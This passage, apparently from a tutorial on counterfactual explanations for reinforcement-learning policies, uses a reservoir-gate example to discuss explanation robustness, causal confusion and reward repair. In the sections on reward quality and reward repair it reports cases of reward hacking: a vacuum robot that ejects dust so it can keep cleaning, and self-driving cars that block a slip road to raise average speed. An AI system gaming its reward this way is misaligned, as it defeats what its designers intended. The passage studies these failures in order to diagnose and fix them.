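The operator can learn more by asking how far each variable would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the policy to open the gates. The policy opens them at 94% storage, at a forecast of 120 or at a river level of 0.5 metres. Changing only the forecast or the river level would never make the storage-only policy open the gates, so these answers are enough to distinguish the two policies.

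If the rule is linear, as the reservoir formula is, the three answers fix the whole decision boundary. The gates open whenever

$$\frac{\Delta\text{storage}}{12}+\frac{\Delta\text{inflow}}{60}-\frac{\Delta\text{river}}{1.5}\;\geq\;1$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change from today's value. Each term is the share of the required change that has taken place. A forecast of 150 is 90 above today's, which is 1.5 times the required change, so the gates open. Multiplying the inequality by 12 gives the weights 1, 0.2 and 8, which are those of the hidden formula.

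The same three answers don't determine the boundary of a neural network. Suppose a network computes the reservoir score but subtracts 0.05 times the rise in storage times the rise in forecast, both measured from today. The extra term is zero whenever only one variable changes, so all three answers stay the same. But with storage at 88% and a forecast of 90, the formula gives a score of 90 and the network gives 81, so the network holds. The example is contrived, but a network's boundary can bend anywhere, and three answers along three straight lines don't show where it lies between those lines.

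Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a general version of this. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the reader already knows. The model's output for one input rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if it leaves a less complex set of functions than the output alone does. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

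By this standard, a counterfactual explanation is informative if the reader knows that the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output can change only so much per unit of input. Suppose the vendor guarantees that the score never moves by more than 2 points per percentage point of storage. The score at 96% storage is 92, so with the other readings unchanged, the gates must also open at every level from 95% to 97%. Knowing only that the function is differentiable, or roughly speaking smooth, isn't enough, because a smooth function can pass through two known points and do almost anything elsewhere.

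Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current explanations of single decisions are meaningless. That seems too strong when an operator has a narrow question. An operator who suspects that the river gauge should read 0.5 metres wants to know what the policy would do at that reading, and one verified counterfactual state is a complete answer. The criticism is much more serious when operators use an explanation to predict what the policy will do, because they then rely on states that nobody has checked.

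### Stating how far the answer extends

The provider can also supply the missing information along with the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a loan applicant whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably make three assumptions:

- More than $14,000 would also be enough (monotonicity).
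- The advice will still work when she is two years older (stability of the counterfactual).
- Applicants much like her would get much the same advice (stability around the input).

A counterfactual is stable in their sense if every variable has a lower and an upper limit, the counterfactual lies strictly between these limits, and the model gives the same output for all values within them. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if it has either kind of stability and uninformative if it has neither, and that monotonicity alone isn't enough to make it informative.

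The 94% state fails this test because it lies on the boundary. If the river rises by 10 centimetres, the score drops to 89.2 and the policy holds instead of opening the gates. The 97% state leaves some margin. The policy opens the gates whenever storage is at least 96%, the forecast is at least 55 and the river is no higher than 2.1 metres. This rule is less elegant than "at 94%", but an operator can safely plan with it. A robustness region gives the corresponding limits around today's state.

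Günther and colleagues put such limits on a card written in plain language. Their example explains why a decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant. According to the card, she should save 100 Deutschmarks or any higher amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and a change in her job or number of dependants may alter the result. Readers can also see from the card when the limits are so tight that the explanation is practically useless. Such limits are easy to find in a decision tree, which already divides the inputs into boxes, but much harder to find for a neural network.

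### Many correct answers and the person who picks one

Today's decision has three single-variable explanations and countless combinations, all correct. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and classifies nearly all existing methods as producing sufficient reasons. In the reservoir, storage of 94% is sufficient to open the gates if the other readings stay the same, but it isn't necessary, because a forecast of 120 would also open them.

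So a variable can be missing from the explanation and still matter a lot. The river level takes 16 points off today's score, more than the shortfall of 12, but an operator who hears only about storage won't learn this. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants, which are the factors that counted most against them. A counterfactual usually names whatever is easiest to change, so it can leave out the main reason for a decision when that reason is something the person can't change.

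Whoever chooses which explanation to give gains some power over the person who receives it. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose to explain how to get a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender. The vendor of a reservoir policy could be similarly tempted. After a flood, "the policy would have opened the gates if the forecast had been higher" shifts the blame to the forecasters, while an equally correct statement about storage does not. Operators should be suspicious if the explanations always name variables that are someone else's responsibility. It helps if operators can choose which variables may change, or see an explanation for each variable.

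Vendors have a reason to resist this, because an attacker can train a copy of the model on counterfactuals, as *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) describes. In the reservoir example, three answers were enough to recover the formula. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to avoid explanation methods that give away their models. A utility would therefore do well to specify in the purchase contract how many questions its operators may ask.

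### Changing a reading and changing the world

"The policy would have opened the gates at a forecast of 120" describes what happens if someone enters 120 as the forecast and leaves the other two numbers unchanged. But rain that doubles the inflow also raises the river below the dam. Suppose the river rises by 1 metre for every extra 60 cubic metres a second. At a forecast of 120, the river level is then 3.0 metres, the score is 82, and the gates stay shut. The policy opens them only when the forecast reaches 240 and the river level reaches 5.0 metres.

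The same problem can arise with loans. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender advises an applicant to increase their income. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment. The lender's model also uses length of employment, but the explanation left it out, so the lender may refuse the loan again. An explanation should therefore list what has to stay the same as well as what has to change. For the reservoir, it should add that the forecast must not fall below 60 and the river must not rise above 2.0 metres.

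Operators will notice the problem when the system reaches the stated value and the policy doesn't react. The program can partly fix this by changing linked variables together, but it needs a causal model, or at least records of how the variables have moved. Records alone can mislead because they don't show whether rain or an earlier release raised the river.

### Reliance on the wrong variable

If two variables nearly always occurred together during training, a policy may have learned to use the wrong one, and it will fail when they stop occurring together. Researchers call this causal confusion. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) give the example of a medical system that learns that arm pain goes with heart attacks and then recommends urgent care for a minor arm injury.

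Their program looks for such mistakes before deployment:

1. It finds critical states, which are those the agent values more highly than any state it could move to next. The moment before a taxi drops off its passenger is one.
2. It trains a second policy that can work with different subsets of the variables, by hiding a randomly chosen subset in each training episode.
3. In each critical state, it sets one variable to a value that produces a rare situation and runs both policies for a few steps.
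4. If the agent's policy does badly and the second policy does well with certain variables hidden, the program reports causal confusion. If the second policy fails with every subset, the change probably just made the task impossible.

In one test, Gajcin and Dusparic gave a simulated taxi an extra variable, a description of the passenger that usually revealed the destination. They scrambled the real destination during training so that the agent would learn to rely on the description. The program found 16 critical states and detected causal confusion in four, one for each possible destination, all at the moment of drop-off. In a small traffic simulation, another agent had learned to copy the car in front, and the program detected a case where the agent followed that car through a red light. The researchers then retrained each agent to use the variables the program recommended, and the program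 no longer found any confusion.

The researchers planted both faults, so the tests show that the program can detect a known fault but don't measure how common such faults are. Several steps also required manual work. For example, Gajcin and Dusparic picked four subsets of variables for the taxi and three for the traffic simulation. The number of possible subsets doubles with each added variable, so a state with 38 variables has about 275 billion.

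As a simpler check, an operator can ask for a counterfactual that changes only the day of the week, if the policy receives it as an input. If one exists, the policy depends on the day, and somebody should find out why. The usual search for the smallest change could easily miss this, because a small change in storage might always be the nearest counterfactual.

### Memory, missing information and unfamiliar states

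Some policies have memory, so their actions depend on past readings as well as current ones. Suppose the reservoir policy also kept the gates closed for three days after the river passed 2.4 metres. It would open them at 94% storage after a quiet week but not after a wet one, even with the same three current readings. If a deterministic policy acts differently on two days with identical readings, it probably has a memory or an input that the operator can't see. An explanation of a policy with memory has to include the history it assumes, and the program may have to search over past readings too.

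An explanation also can't include anything the policy doesn't receive as input. If a crew is repairing the riverbank downstream today, the operator has an excellent reason to keep the gates shut. The policy also keeps them shut, but only because of its score, and it may open them tomorrow while the crew is still at work. No counterfactual will reveal this danger, since they all involve storage, the forecast or the river level. The vendor can reduce the risk by displaying the full list of inputs next to each explanation, so that operators can compare it with what they know.

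Even when the inputs are complete, a counterfactual state may lie far from anything in the training data. The policy will still choose an action there, but without having learned from similar states. For example, a forecast of 240 with the river at 5.0 metres may never have occurred in the simulator. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) found that models with similar predictive performance differ substantially in their counterfactuals, and attributes the differences to the distance to the decision boundary and the amount of nearby data. The experiments concerned classifiers, but the result suggests that two policies that run a reservoir equally well could yield different explanations for the same day.

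The program can show how many recorded days resemble the counterfactual state, and a low number is a warning. A vendor could also train several policies and compare their answers. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) suggests addressing the problem during training, since models that withstand adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes designed to flip the output) tend to have more meaningful counterfactuals.

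### Whether the action was any good

A counterfactual is based on the policy's own rule, even when that rule is bad. As an example of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a badly designed reward, Gajcin and Dusparic mention a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. A correct counterfactual might be that the robot would have kept the dust if the floor had still been dirty. That describes the robot's behaviour accurately but doesn't show that the reward is at fault.

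The 94% figure also doesn't show whether the reward is well designed. A policy could hold until 94% because its designers weighed flood damage carefully, or because they left flood damage out of the reward and penalised every gate movement. Operators should suspect the reward when they understand an explanation but would still have acted differently. Comparing counterfactual outcomes helps, particularly if the comparison includes consequences the operator cares about as well as the reward.

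### When the policy changes

Suppose the utility retrains the policy on new data and the threshold moves from 90 to 92. At 94% storage the score is still 90, so the gates now stay shut until storage reaches 96%. The old explanation was correct when the operator read it, but the operator may remember it for years.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, distinguish four ways in which an explanation can be fragile:

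- Retraining changes the model.
- Several models perform about equally well, and the explanation is correct for only some of them.
- The person or system ends up close to the counterfactual state but not exactly on it, for example at 93.8% storage.
- Two nearly identical inputs get very different explanations.

The reservoir example also illustrates the last kind. Suppose the program changes one variable at a time and tries storage first. With the river at 2.7 metres, it reports that the policy would have opened the gates at 99.6% storage. With the river at 2.8 metres, storage would have to be 100.4%, which is impossible, so the program reports a forecast of 152 instead. An operator who saw both explanations would probably think the policy's priorities had changed.

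A program can protect against retraining by looking for a robust counterfactual, one that remains valid if the model changes somewhat. Such a counterfactual is usually further past the decision boundary. For example, at 97% storage the score is 93, so the policy would still open the gates if the threshold rose to 93.

That trade-off is good for a loan applicant, who may need months to raise the money and wants to be sure of then getting the loan. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must honour even after changing its model. The trade-off is worse for an operator. "The gates will open at 97%" stays true after retraining, but an operator who relies on it will not expect a release at 94%. A utility can instead run the program again after each retraining and tell its operators which explanations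 no longer hold. The robust figure is useful as a second number in material that should stay correct for a long time, such as a training manual.

### What a robustness guarantee covers

*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual as robust if the neural network still gives it the intended output after any change that moves each parameter up or down by at most $\delta$.

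This is easy to check for the reservoir formula. The parameters are the three weights and the threshold, and the worst case is the one where each moves in the direction that makes opening less likely. At 97% storage, with the forecast at 60 and the river at 2.0 metres, the margin over the threshold shrinks by

$$(97+60+2+1)\,\delta=160\,\delta$$

The margin is 3 points, so the counterfactual is robust for $\delta$ up to 0.01875. The 94% state has no margin, so it fails for any $\delta$ above zero.

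In a neural network, increasing a weight in an early layer may raise or lower the output, depending on the weights in later layers, so the program can't find the worst direction for each weight separately. Marzari and colleagues prove that deciding whether some model in the set reverses the output is NP-complete, so here too no known method is fast in every case.

Their proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether its variables can be set to true or false so that a long list of conditions all hold. A puzzle with 50 variables has over a quadrillion possible combinations. In the corresponding network, certain weights represent true or false by their position within their permitted range, and the output flips only if these choices satisfy every condition. A program that always settled the robustness question quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Marzari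 and Marchesini, in *Tackling Environment Sustainability Challenges via Reinforcement Learning and Counterfactual Explanations*, name the hardness of verifying neural networks as an open problem for using counterfactual explanations in power grids and other environmental systems.

Marzari and colleagues therefore test a random sample of models. If the counterfactual passes for all $n$ of them, one can say with confidence $\alpha$ that it holds for at least a fraction $R$ of all models in the set, where

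$$\alpha = 1-R^{\,n}$$

If fewer than 99.5% of the models passed, the chance of drawing 1,378 passing models in a row would be less than $0.995^{1378}$, or about 0.1%. So after 1,378 passes, one can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of the models would fail. To find the largest $\delta$ for which all the sampled models pass, the program APΔS starts with a tiny value, doubles it until some model fails, and then narrows the range.

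The guarantee applies to feed-forward networks that make a yes-or-no decision, provided the network keeps its architecture and no parameter changes by more than $\delta$. It also assumes that all models within that range are equally likely, whereas retraining shifts parameters in particular directions, possibly by more than $\delta$. When Marzari and colleagues retrained their networks with more data, the largest parameter change was 0.07 in one data set and 1.28 in another. In every data set it was well above the $\delta$ they had planned for, so the guarantee didn't apply. Even so, all of APΔS's explanations remained valid in three of the four data sets, and 94% did in the fourth.

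In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) show that whether an explanation survives depends heavily on how the model changes. They tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four data sets, using the same eight kinds of model change for each. On a breast cancer data set, 94% of APΔS's explanations survived small parameter changes, but only 11% survived when the same network was retrained on the same data from a different random start, and 16% survived a change of architecture. APΔS's guarantee covers the small parameter changes, which altered fewer than 1% of the models' predictions, compared with almost 5% for a new random start.

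Other methods did much better. At least 99.4% of RobX's explanations survived each kind of change in each data set. RobX tests whether the model's output is stable around a candidate and, if it isn't, moves the candidate towards a real training example that passes the test. This puts its explanations farther from the original case. With a stricter stability threshold, the average change on a set of credit data rose from 0.96 to 1.37 typical spreads per variable, without any gain in robustness. APΔS always produced the closest explanations. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, instead require the model to be confident about the counterfactual and consistent in its predictions there.

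All these tests used classifiers, not reinforcement learning policies. A policy that chooses between "hold" and "open" has the same form as a yes-or-no classifier, so the same calculation would apply. But retraining a policy can also change which states the system visits, which none of the tests included. A utility should at least ask its vendor how it updates the policy. Briefly training the existing network further may keep the parameters within $\delta$, while training a new one from scratch almost certainly won't. Jiang and colleagues also found no user experiments in the work they surveyed, so it is unclear how people react when an explanation stops being true.

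### A checklist for one explanation

An operator or engineer can ask these questions before relying on an explanation. The answers are for the explanation "the policy would have opened the gates at 94% storage".

| Question | Answer for the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Did the program run the current version of the policy on the counterfactual state? | Yes. The score is 90, and the policy opens the gates. |
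| Which readings did it hold fixed, and are they likely to stay there? | The forecast at 60 and the river at 2.0 metres. If the river rises to 2.5 metres, the gates stay shut at 94%. |
| How much room is there around the answer? | None at 94%. At 97%, the river could rise to 2.3 metres. |
| Does the answer also hold beyond the stated value? | Yes, up to 100%. |
| What are the answers for the other variables? | A forecast of 120 or a river level of 0.5 metres. |
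| Does the policy react to anything it should ignore, or remember past readings? | No. It uses only the three current readings. |
| What does the operator know that the policy doesn't? | For example, that a crew is working on the riverbank. |
| How many recorded days resemble the counterfactual state? | The log has to show this. If there are none, the policy's action there is untested. |
| Does the operator's decision depend on consequences? | Yes, if the operator is considering an override. Opening the gates today would raise the river to 2.5 metres, above the alarm level. |

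## Using explanations to adjust the agent

The reservoir operator may understand why the policy holds at 82% storage and still think the gates should be open. The disagreement may come from a wrong reading, a mistaken expectation on the operator's part, a reward that omits something important, or too little training in states like today's. The operator should find the cause before retraining the policy, because retraining is expensive and wouldn't fix a broken gauge.

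### Finding the cause

The readings are the quickest thing to check. The program looks for a counterfactual state that changes a single reading by no more than its plausible error. Today a wrong forecast is the most likely reason the gates stayed shut, since an error only twice the usual size would explain it. The operator should therefore get a second forecast, and also check that neither gauge is stuck, since a stuck gauge can be wrong by any amount.

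If the readings are right, the operator needs counterfactual outcomes. The program simulates holding and opening today, with the policy making all later decisions, and calculates which future earns more reward. The operator judges which future is better. Since the policy held, the two answers together point to the cause:

| | Holding earns more reward | Opening earns more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Operator now prefers holding | The operator's expectation was wrong | The policy did well despite its reward, and more training could make it worse |
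| Operator still prefers opening | The reward omits something or weighs it wrongly | The policy had poor training in this region |

With a steady inflow of 60, the river alarm comes tomorrow if the gates open today and on day 3 if they stay shut, and by day 4 the two futures are the same. Suppose the reward only subtracts 10 for each alarm, with a discount factor of 0.9. An alarm tomorrow then reduces the return by 10 and one on day 3 reduces it by 8.1, so keeping the gates shut gives a return 1.9 higher just because the alarm comes later. The operator still prefers opening them, which leaves ten points more free space for the next two days in case of a storm. The reward is at fault because it gives no credit for free space.

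If the weather is random, the program has to average over many simulated runs, and a small difference in reward may be noise.

Other signs of poor training include a policy that switches back and forth between neighbouring states and training records that contain few states like today's. Elashkin and Grumberg found that robustness regions and nearest counterfactual states reflected a policy's progress from erratic to stable behaviour during training. A developer who has saved several versions of the policy can compare their robustness regions around today's state. If the region still changes a lot between the last few versions, the policy probably needed more training there.

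### Choosing the least invasive adjustment

The best adjustment removes the cause and changes as few other decisions as possible. The table lists adjustments from least to most invasive. Its second column shows one sensible way to divide responsibility for them, but each utility has to decide this for itself.

| Adjustment | Who could make it | Decisions it affects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
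| Correct a reading or change the environment | Operator or maintenance crew | Those that depend on the reading or the changed condition | Someone enters a false value to get the action they want |
| Override once | Operator on duty | Today's, and later ones through the changed storage | The policy undoes the override, or the problem returns |
| Add a constraint | Plant engineer, after consulting the operators | All those in states the constraint covers | It covers states that nobody thought about |
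| Change the reward | Developer, with those who set the plant's objectives | Possibly all, once the policy has trained on the new reward | A small change in the reward alters the policy a lot |
| Retrain from scratch | Developer | Possibly all | New faults appear, and old explanations stop being true |

Entering a forecast of 120 would open the gates today, but it would falsify the log and mislead everyone else who uses the forecast. An override would also open the gates, and it would keep the log accurate. Operators can also change the environment, for example by restoring the conditions the agent is used to, as Singh and colleagues propose for their kitchen agent. At a reservoir, they might ask the upstream dam's operators to hold back water.

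An override suits a situation that is unlikely to recur, such as a crew working on the riverbank. If operators keep overriding the policy in similar states, that is a reason to make a lasting change to the agent.

Changing the reward addresses the cause in the reservoir example. A penalty of 0.2 a day for each point of storage above 80% would total 4.1 if the gates stay shut today and 0.7 if they open. The difference of 3.4 is larger than the 1.9 gained by keeping the gates shut and delaying the alarm, so opening them now has a total reward 1.5 higher. However, the penalty also applies in a drought, when the reservoir should be as full as possible, and the retrained policy might then release water that people need. The developer could limit the penalty to the flood season, but would still have to test the new policy in every season.

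### A lower threshold or a narrow constraint

An engineer who can edit the reservoir formula might lower the threshold from 90 to 78, today's score. If the inflow stays at 60, the gates then open every second day starting today instead of the day after tomorrow. Storage is ten points lower from tomorrow on, but the change causes one extra alarm.

The lower threshold also opens the gates in states very different from today's. At 70% storage, with a forecast of 120 and a river level of 2.0 metres, the score is 70 + 24 − 16 = 78, so the gates open although the reservoir has plenty of room. They also open at 90% storage in a dry spell, with a forecast of 10 and the river at 1.0 metres. One day of that release would lower storage by nine points.

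A neural network has no formula to edit, but an engineer can get much the same effect by adding a bonus to the value of opening. The bonus would apply in every state, so it would have similar side effects.

A constraint can be narrower. Suppose the engineer adds the rule "open when storage is at least 80% and the forecast is at least 60" and leaves all other decisions to the policy. The rule opens the gates today and leaves them shut in the other two states. But it doesn't check the river level, so it would also open the gates when the river is already in flood. Adding "and the river is no higher than 2.0 metres" prevents this.

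The engineer should list the states to test and write down the wanted action for each one before trying any change. This table compares the original policy with the three changes:

| Storage, forecast, river | Reason for testing | Original | Threshold 78 | Constraint | Constraint with river limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82%, 60, 2.0 m | Today's state | hold | open | open | open |
| 94%, 60, 2.0 m | Already opens and should continue to | open | open | open | open |
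| 70%, 120, 2.0 m | Same score as today | hold | open | hold | hold |
| 90%, 10, 1.0 m | Dry spell | hold | open | hold | hold |
| 79%, 100, 2.0 m | Just outside the constraint | hold | open | hold | hold |
| 80%, 60, 2.5 m | River still high after a release | hold | hold | open | hold |
| 82%, 60, 4.0 m | River in flood | hold | hold | open | hold |

The state with 79% storage reveals a weakness in both constraints. Under either one, the agent opens the gates at 80% storage with a forecast of 60, when keeping them shut would bring storage to 86% tomorrow, but keeps them shut at 79% with a forecast of 100, which would bring storage to 89%. Rules with sharp limits often produce such inconsistencies, and testing states just outside the limits is a good way to find them.

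If the engineer adds the constraint without a river limit and the inflow stays at 60, the system will reach the state with the river at 2.5 metres in three days. The gates then open for the second day in a row, while the river is already above its alarm level of 2.4 metres.

No version of the constraint would allow the gates to open today without triggering the alarm. A release raises the river by half a metre, so the limit would have to be 1.9 metres to prevent alarms, and that would keep the gates shut today. Someone has to decide whether the extra free space is worth an alarm.

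After the change, the engineer should also run the new controller on logged days from past years and review every decision that differs. The explanation program must query the policy and the constraint together. If it queries only the policy, it will keep reporting that the gates open at 94%, although the constraint now opens them at 80%.

### Asking which differences should not matter

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) use counterfactuals to teach an agent what to ignore. In their example, a household robot has trained with ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner sends it to fetch a glass one. The owner can't easily tell whether the glass, the mug's position or the coffee table caused the crash. Retraining the robot through reinforcement learning would be expensive and would require an owner who is an expert at designing rewards. Their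 method works as follows:

1. The user demonstrates once what the robot should have done.
2. The program changes features of the scene, such as an object's colour or material. It looks for the fewest changes that bring the policy's actions within a small tolerance of the demonstrated ones at every step.
3. The user compares the failed run with the successful run in the changed scene, and says whether the difference should matter for the task.
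4. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with every other value of that feature and trains the existing policy further on the copies.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 20 people, two of whom had worked with machine learning. The participants gave 240 responses on three simulated tasks: moving to a coloured goal, using a key to get through a door, and placing objects with a robot arm. They named the cause of a failure significantly more often when they saw the counterfactual run as well as the failed one. The gain was largest for the robot arm task, which had far more possible causes of failure than the other two.

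Part of the gain may come from practice, because participants seem to have answered the questions twice. Peng and colleagues call the study a comparison between groups, but they describe showing participants the failure, asking for its cause, and then repeating the questions with the counterfactual.

When a difference did matter, participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the remaining cases, the method would teach the agent to ignore something important. An operator who wrongly marked the river level as irrelevant would get a policy that releases water regardless of flooding downstream.

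The researchers, not the participants, adjusted the agents, using demonstrations supplied by a program. During this further training, they varied the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random one the rest of the time. More accurate answers led to better policies for the same amount of training. The original policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on a policy trained by trial and error.

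The method suits a policy that reacts to something it should ignore. If the reservoir policy opened the gates on weekdays but not on Sundays, the operator could mark the day of the week as irrelevant, and the program would copy the correct decision to all seven days. The method can't repair a missing objective. Knowing the cause doesn't guarantee a successful repair either, since ACTER's action sequences didn't help people correct crashes any better than simpler explanations did.

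### The smallest change to the policy

The counterfactuals so far change the state or the action. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, change the policy. Their method, COUNTERPOL, takes a target return from the user and looks for the policy closest to the original one that achieves it:

$$\pi_{cf}=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\big|J_{\pi}-R_{target}\big|+k\,D_{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

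$J_\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $R_{target}$ is the return the user asked for. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the original policy $\pi_0$, and $k$ sets the weight of that difference. The user then compares how the two policies behave.

In a lunar landing game, the original policy averaged a return of 50 and tended to drop quickly halfway down and land near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, the new policy descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it fell freely and landed outside them. A two-legged walker originally knelt on its right leg and strode with its left. It walked upright with a higher target, but knelt more and began to drag itself along with a lower one. Returns also came close to their targets in three simpler tasks.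 For example, a pole-balancing policy's return rose from 236 to 451 with a target of 450.

These changes are less certain to be the smallest possible. The penalty for leaving the original policy can stop the search before it reaches the target, so after every few updates the program replaces $\pi_0$ with the current policy. The final policy is close to the last replacement but may be far from the original. In one pole-balancing test, lowering the return from 368 to 250 took an average of 1,340 replacements.

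Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, their method is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, a standard way of training policies in small steps. Asking how the policy could do as well as possible therefore amounts to training it further. This can help when a policy was poorly trained, because the differences between the old and new policies show where training fell short. If the reward itself is bad, further training doesn't fix it, so a reservoir policy that got no reward for free space would just get better at postponing alarms.

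*BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the return with a measure of a particular behaviour. In its example, reducing a car's collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1 requires slowing down more often when another vehicle is close ahead, while the policy stays nearly the same elsewhere. An operator could act on this explanation more easily than on one about a change in the return. But *BXRL* notes that several policy changes may be equally small, and which one the search finds may depend on where it starts.

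In *Explaining Black Box Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Policies*, Movin, Junior and colleagues (2023) train a policy to show in which states the agent could have acted differently to reach another outcome. For the reservoir, these states might include the days on which an earlier release would have prevented a spill, and an engineer could use them to draft a constraint.

COUNTERPOL's experiments had no participants. The method also assumes a policy that chooses its actions with some randomness, which the reservoir policy doesn't.

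### Seeing what the reward favours

Some agents learn their reward from human demonstrations or feedback and store it in a neural network, so an operator who suspects that the reward is wrong may be unable to read it. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain such a reward by showing the user two short sequences of events that start in the same state, with the average reward of each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

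The program scores candidate pairs on six criteria, preferring pairs that differ a lot in reward but are otherwise similar, start at an important decision, are realistic and short, and add something to the pairs the user has already seen. A tree search found better pairs than a simpler method that deviates from the original course for a few steps and then follows the policy again. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the simpler method.

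Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person. The network learned from 800 pairs from a small grid game about rescuing people from a burning building, then predicted the rewards of new courses of events. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they left much of the variation in those rewards unexplained. A person would probably need far fewer than 800 examples to notice one glaring omission, but nobody has tested this method on people.

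For the reservoir, the useful comparison is between releasing water today and holding it. If the rewards for these two actions differ only by the penalty for an alarm, the operator can see that the reward function gives no value to free space.

### Correcting the reward from feedback

Once people have found something missing from the reward, they still have to express it as a number. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITERS, a method that lets a person point to unwanted behaviour instead. The person, rather than the program, provides the explanation.

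After the agent has trained for a while, the person looks at its most successful runs and marks any unwanted stretch. The person explains the objection by naming a variable, an action or a rule, such as "more than five deliveries in a week". The program makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch by keeping the part the person objected to and randomising the rest. A neural network learns to recognise the behaviour from these variants, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round of training.

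Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks with something missing from the reward. An agent in a grid received no penalty for turning and turned on the spot forever, a car changed lanes too often, and a shop ordered stock without counting the cost of delivery. The agents learned the intended behaviour after an average of 3 marked stretches of behaviour in the grid, 123 for the car and 4 for the shop. The car needed the most feedback because it could change lanes in many different ways.

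In the grid, the largest penalty didn't work fastest, possibly because it also discouraged good actions. On the highway, only the largest penalty reduced lane changes.

Gajcin and colleagues write that either a developer or a user could give the feedback, but all of it came from a program that applied a fixed rule for what counted as unwanted. An operator would probably be less consistent. The method also assumes that the task has a clear beginning and end, so applying it to a reservoir that runs all year would require a way to choose which weeks to show.

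Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for even less. The person compares a run of the current policy with a run of a reference policy, such as the one the plant used before, and says which is better. The program adds a learned correction $g$ to the reward that people wrote:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{written}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

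Training favours corrections that leave the written reward unchanged where it matches the person's preferences. Where it doesn't, training favours lowering the reward of the run the person rejected, because a faulty reward usually gives too much credit to bad behaviour.

They tested this on simulators of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and on a small grid game. In the traffic simulator, the written reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. In all four tests, the repaired reward led to policies that were better than the reference policy and at least as good as those from every other method of learning or repairing the reward.

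Several competing methods sometimes got worse as they received more feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in the policy's performance. Their own method was more stable, but in the insulin simulator its policy also got worse when they kept training it on the repaired reward. A utility should therefore test the policy again after every round, even if the change to the reward looks minor.

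Here too, a program gave the answers, using the true reward that a person is assumed to have in mind. Some of the simulators are fairly realistic, but no doctor or traffic controller took part.

### Training a model to have better counterfactuals

A developer can also adjust the model to make its explanations more useful. During training, *Counterfactual Training* generates a counterfactual for each of some training examples and penalises the model if the counterfactual looks unlike real examples of the target class. It also saves half-finished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original examples, and trains the model not to change its output in response to such small differences.

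The developer can mark variables that people can't change, such as age. The program then doesn't penalise implausible values in those variables, which pushes the model to rely more on the others.

On average across nine data sets, the counterfactuals became 16% or 25% more plausible, depending on the measure. When some variables had to stay fixed, the changes needed for a different result shrank by about 18% on average but grew on two of the data sets. The search also failed more often. On census data, it found a counterfactual for 68% of cases, compared with 99% after ordinary training.

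The developer doesn't have to restart training, since the method also worked when applied only during the second half. For a reservoir, it might produce a policy that depends less on variables nobody can control and whose counterfactual states resemble days that occur in practice. But protecting every uncontrollable variable would be a mistake, because an operator needs a policy that responds strongly to inflow, which depends on the weather.

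All nine data sets were classification problems, and extending the method to other kinds of task is still future work. Unlike a classifier, the reservoir policy learns from rewards and has no labelled examples of days when opening the gates was correct. A developer would need a substitute, such as days when experienced operators opened them.

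## Testing whether explanations help people

An operator may decide as before even after seeing an explanation that is correct, changes only one variable and describes a state the reservoir will reach in two days. Only a test with people can show whether an explanation improves decisions, and few researchers run one. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

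### What a test can measure

| Measure | Example for the reservoir | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Storage is 90%, the forecast 80 and the river at 2.0 metres. Will the policy open the gates? | Whether opening is a good idea |
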